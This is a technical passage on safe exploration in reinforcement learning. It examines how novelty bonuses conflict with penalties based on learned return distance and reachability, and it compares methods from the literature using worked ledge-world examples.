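Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a related estimate, a classifier that predicts whether each state is reversible. If its error is at most δ in every state, the value of the resulting policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

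$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards and ε sets how far the penalty for irreversible states lies below $R_{\min}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a negligible ε and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 200. But the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty unless δ is below 0.005. The actual loss may be much smaller than this worst case. Still, the theorem gives little comfort to a designer whose estimator is only roughly right.

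### When an unfamiliar state looks irreversible

The main conflict between the two tasks comes from training. Quasimetric reinforcement learning and contrastive methods both push two states apart unless something in the data keeps them close. When the agent reaches a state for the first time, no recorded step leads out of it. By Chowdhury and colleagues' result for regions without exits, the ideal return distance is then the cap. Until the agent moves on, the estimate therefore can't distinguish a new state from one with no way back, such as the bottom of a cliff.

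*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a table that initially counts every state as unreachable from every other. Each observed step then updates the table with any shorter routes it reveals. A neural network can do better by generalizing, since a new corridor may look like many old ones. But its estimate for a very unusual state is a guess, and a novelty bonus sends the agent to such states.

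Suppose a two-way passage leads from B to a new state E, and the agent has entered E once, on the last step of an episode. The true return distance is 1, but the data contain no step from E to B, so the estimate is 50. If the agent gets 1 for novelty and loses 0.1 per step of return distance, entering E appears to be worth 1 − 5 = −4, although its true value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The agent therefore stays away from E and never records the step back, so the estimate stays at 50 even with more training.

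If the estimated return distance of a real drop is too low, the agent takes the drop, and the data it then records from the ground raise the estimate. Training therefore corrects optimistic errors, though only after a fall, while pessimistic errors persist.

The experiments on detection could not reveal this problem. Hu and Chowdhury and colleagues trained on recordings collected beforehand, so the estimates did not influence where the agent went. Krakovna and colleagues let the agent learn while it acted, but it began with purely random actions and became fully greedy only after 9,000 of its 10,000 episodes. This exploration gives the agent many chances to cross a harmless passage that it would otherwise avoid because of the penalty, but it also requires a simulator in which thousands of accidents do no harm.

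A designer can choose which error to start with by setting the initial values in the return table of Sorstkins and colleagues, where values near 1 treat every action as reversible and values near 0 treat every action as irreversible. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry that starts at 1 needs seven failed returns to fall below one half, so the agent may jump off the same ledge seven times before the table rates the jump as more likely irreversible than not. An entry that starts at 0 needs seven successful returns to rise above one half, and an agent that avoids the action will never make them.

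### Ensembles, attempted returns and separate heads

A common remedy for unfamiliar inputs is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. If their outputs differ, the designer treats the answer as uncertain. This works poorly here because the objective trains every network to put the distance of an unseen return at the cap, so their outputs can match and still be wrong.

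Training each network on a random half of the recordings helps if a single recording contains a return. About half of the networks will learn from that recording, and the disagreement between networks shows that the return is possible but rarely seen. If no recording contains a return, the networks agree again. The designer would learn more from a count of recorded attempts to leave s', which distinguishes a state that the agent has repeatedly failed to leave from one that it has never tried to leave.

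The agent can also check whether a move is reversible by trying to go back. In the example of the passage to E, one step back would lower the estimated return distance from 50 to 1. For a corridor of 20 new positions, the agent can walk to the end and back in 40 steps. With a quasimetric, this round trip gives the return distance between every pair of positions in the corridor. Exploring this way takes twice as long but leaves no false alarms there.

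Leave No Trace, an earlier algorithm that Xie and colleagues discuss, makes such attempts routine. It trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting states and requests help if the agent doesn't arrive. Xie and colleagues' agent requests help when it predicts that its current state is irreversible. In their object-manipulation tasks, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. An agent on a real ledge still has to fall before it can try to return, so this remedy suits settings where a person or a simulator can put it back.

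A third option is to share the encoder and give each task its own output head. The novelty head can then train on recent episodes and reflect the current policy, while the return head trains on every recording and estimates the shortest way back. This removes the conflict over habits and old data, but it doesn't supply returns missing from the recordings, and both heads still depend on the same encoder. If the encoder gives brown grass and green grass the same embedding, neither head can detect that the agent has damaged the field.

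### Adding both terms to the reward

Even a perfect distance leaves open how much exploration should count against the loss of a way back. The simplest combination is a single reward,

$$r + \beta \cdot \text{novelty} - \lambda \cdot \min(\text{return distance}, L),$$

where r is the task reward and L is the cap. Let β = 1, λ = 0.1 and L = 50. Suppose there is no task reward, the agent has seen the whole platform, and it can stand still at no cost.

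Without stairs, the agent receives a single penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the drop. Each new state on the ground adds a reward of 1. If we ignore discounting and the small penalties for ordinary steps, the drop gives a net gain when the ground contains more than five new states.

The ordinary penalties barely change this. Reaching C is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and each later new state is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

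| New states on the ground, including C | Total reward for dropping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.1 | stay |
| 5 | −0.4 | stay |
| 6 | 0.5 | drop |
| 20 | 13.1 | drop |

The drop is equally irreversible in every row. With stairs, its penalty is only 0.1 × 10 = 1. The novelty of C exactly cancels this penalty, so one more discovery makes the drop worthwhile.

Discounting changes how many new states make the jump worthwhile, for reasons that have little to do with safety. At γ = 0.9, the agent needs eight instead of six. At γ = 0.8, no number is enough, because the later discoveries are together worth at most 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 3.6, which is less than the loss of 4. A designer who raises γ to help the agent plan further ahead could therefore also make it willing to jump.

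Raising λ isn't a good way to prevent the jump, because it also penalizes ordinary steps. In MiniGrid, undoing one step forward takes five steps, so a λ of 0.2 cancels the whole bonus for a new square. Raising the cap L doesn't change the penalty for those steps. With L = 5,000, the penalty for the drop is 500, more than the total novelty bonus an agent could collect in 500 steps. But a false alarm then carries the same penalty, which gives the agent even less reason to try an unfamiliar passage.

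Episodic memory also makes the ground count as new in every episode, so an agent that has explored it in a hundred earlier episodes can still earn enough reward to justify another jump.

There are also permanent choices that neither term can settle. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring some day. At startup the agent permanently chooses either inspection or play. If it chooses inspection, it learns at once whether the machine will ring at some point, and the display stays dark from then on. If it chooses play, it sees an endless stream of random digits and colours, which contain no information about the alarm. Under a bonus for rarely seen observations, every optimal policy over 64 or more steps chooses play and permanently gives up the chance to learn the answer by inspection. A penalty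 on return distance would not help, because both modes are equally irreversible.

### Limiting the way back

A designer can forbid irreversible steps instead of penalizing them. With a limit of 10 on the return distance, the agent may drop from the ledge only if there are stairs. The novelty bonus affects only the choice among permitted steps, so it can't override the limit, however large it is.

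Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, developed a limit of this kind long before learned quasimetrics. Their agent maximizes an exploration bonus but must be able to return to a home state with probability at least δ if recalled at a random time. A stricter version requires it to return within a fixed number of steps. Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so they enforce a more cautious condition that is easier to compute.

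The test used a simulated rover exploring 2 km² of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty in its height map, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

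Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore improved exploration, because a stuck rover can't see the rest of the map. The same happened in randomly generated grid worlds. Too much caution made exploration worse, though, and at a required probability of 1 the rover could not explore safely at all.

The rover could learn about unfamiliar terrain before visiting it because it measured heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel call this ability critical for safety. In one of the grid worlds, the agent at first rejected a move because it knew of no way back, then saw more of the map and found that the move was safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly uses a statistical model to predict the safety of unvisited states from nearby measurements. Its agent visits only states from which it can return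 to those it already considers safe. Among the candidates that could extend this safe set, it picks the one it is least certain about. A learned return distance lacks such advance information unless the observations reveal what lies ahead. If the estimated distance for unfamiliar states is at the cap, a hard limit rules them out completely, whereas a large enough reward could still outweigh a penalty.

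Moldovan and Abbeel also give two examples that a limit on each step's return distance would miss:

- **Repeated risks.** An action may be acceptable once and unacceptable as a habit. If each use has a 1% chance of breaking the agent, 100 uses break it 63% of the time, although every single use passes the same test.
- **Unknown routes.** The agent may know that a way back exists without knowing which of two routes it is. Each network in an ensemble could then give a short return distance, each by a different route, and the agreement would hide the problem.

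Short return trips can also add up. If an agent takes 100 steps that each need up to 10 steps to undo, it may need 1,000 steps to get back to where it started. A robot with limited fuel needs a limit on the distance from its current state to its base, and the same directional estimate can provide that distance.

A hard limit also rules out tasks that need a permanent change, as many Sokoban levels do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid this no matter how large the reward.

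### Counting what a step puts out of reach

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty that measures how much reachability the agent gives up. They define the reachability R(x; y) as the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[\gamma_r^N]$ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. The successor distance under the best policy is −log R, so a designer who has learned that distance can compute the reachability from it.

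Relative reachability compares the agent's current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

Here S is the set of all states. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and deterministic transitions, the formula gives the share of states that the agent could have reached but now can't. Dropping from the ledge without stairs makes A and B unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If the platform had 98 states, the penalty would be 98/100 = 0.98. The return distance is at the cap in both cases.

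This matters when some permanent change is unavoidable. In Krakovna and colleagues' Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way. On the short route, it pushes the box into a corner permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable, though the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement. A penalty based only on whether the baseline is still reachable gives both routes the maximum penalty, and agents trained with it took the short one. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer one. These results are averages over 20 seeds in a very small world.

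The exact formula needs the reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grids. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative subset. A directional distance makes this cheap if the subset is the agent's episodic memory. With A and B in memory, $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and standing still as the baseline, the penalties are:

| Step | Average loss of reachability |
|---|---|
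| B to A | 0.05 |
| B to C, with stairs | 0.58 |
| B to C, without stairs | 0.95 |

These numbers come from the same distances, from C back to A and B, that a swapped novelty bonus would reward the agent for increasing. The shortcut ignores unexplored rooms on the platform, which the agent also gives up. Including them would require distances for states that no recording contains.

The choice of baseline also matters. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi world, a belt carries a dish to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, the relative reachability penalty leads the agent to take the dish away, because eating it is irreversible. A plain return-distance penalty creates a similar incentive. Each movement of the belt is irreversible, so the agent receives the maximum penalty at every step until the belt is empty, and it can end these penalties by removing the dish.

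Comparing each action with doing nothing on that one step avoids this. But as Flo notes in an Alignment Newsletter summary, the comparison can miss delayed effects and gives the agent no reason to prevent them once they are under way. Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen next if the agent stayed idle, which catches delayed effects such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. The method still depends on idleness being harmless. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the method would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

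### The closest existing systems

No published system appears to train one distance and use it both as a novelty bonus and as a check for irreversible steps. Xie and colleagues describe earlier work that uses reachability either to avoid irreversible actions or to guide exploration towards hard-to-reach states. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) combines information about what follows a state and what precedes it, but only to improve exploration.

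The nearest match is the method of Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*. It learns a single number h(s) for each state, which should rise as time passes. States with more broken vases, for example, should get higher values because vases break more often than they mend. The training data come from random actions, since a skilled repairer's recordings would teach the opposite. For a step from s to s', let η = h(s') − h(s). Rahaman and colleagues propose two uses for η:

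- **Safety penalty.** The agent loses β · max(η, 0), so it pays for steps that are hard to reverse. The reward it starts from may already include an exploration bonus.
- **Curiosity reward.** The agent receives −η, so it gains by reaching states that random actions seldom lead to.

Both terms discourage the drop from the ledge because it raises h. The curiosity reward therefore encourages the agent to work against the arrow of time, for example by swinging up a pendulum, rather than to see new places. Rahaman and colleagues expect this reward to be less useful when a task requires irreversible steps.

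Another problem with using one number per state, h, is that its changes cancel along a path, so the total curiosity reward for an episode is h at the start minus h at the end. An agent that explores the whole world and returns to its starting state therefore receives a total curiosity reward of zero.

The same cancellation affects training, which maximizes the average change in h per step. For a recording of T steps, that average is the last value of h minus the first, divided by T. In the ledge world with stairs, a random agent keeps circling between platform and ground, so in a long recording the average approaches zero for any bounded h. As a result, h barely changes at the drop, although the drop still takes ten steps to undo.
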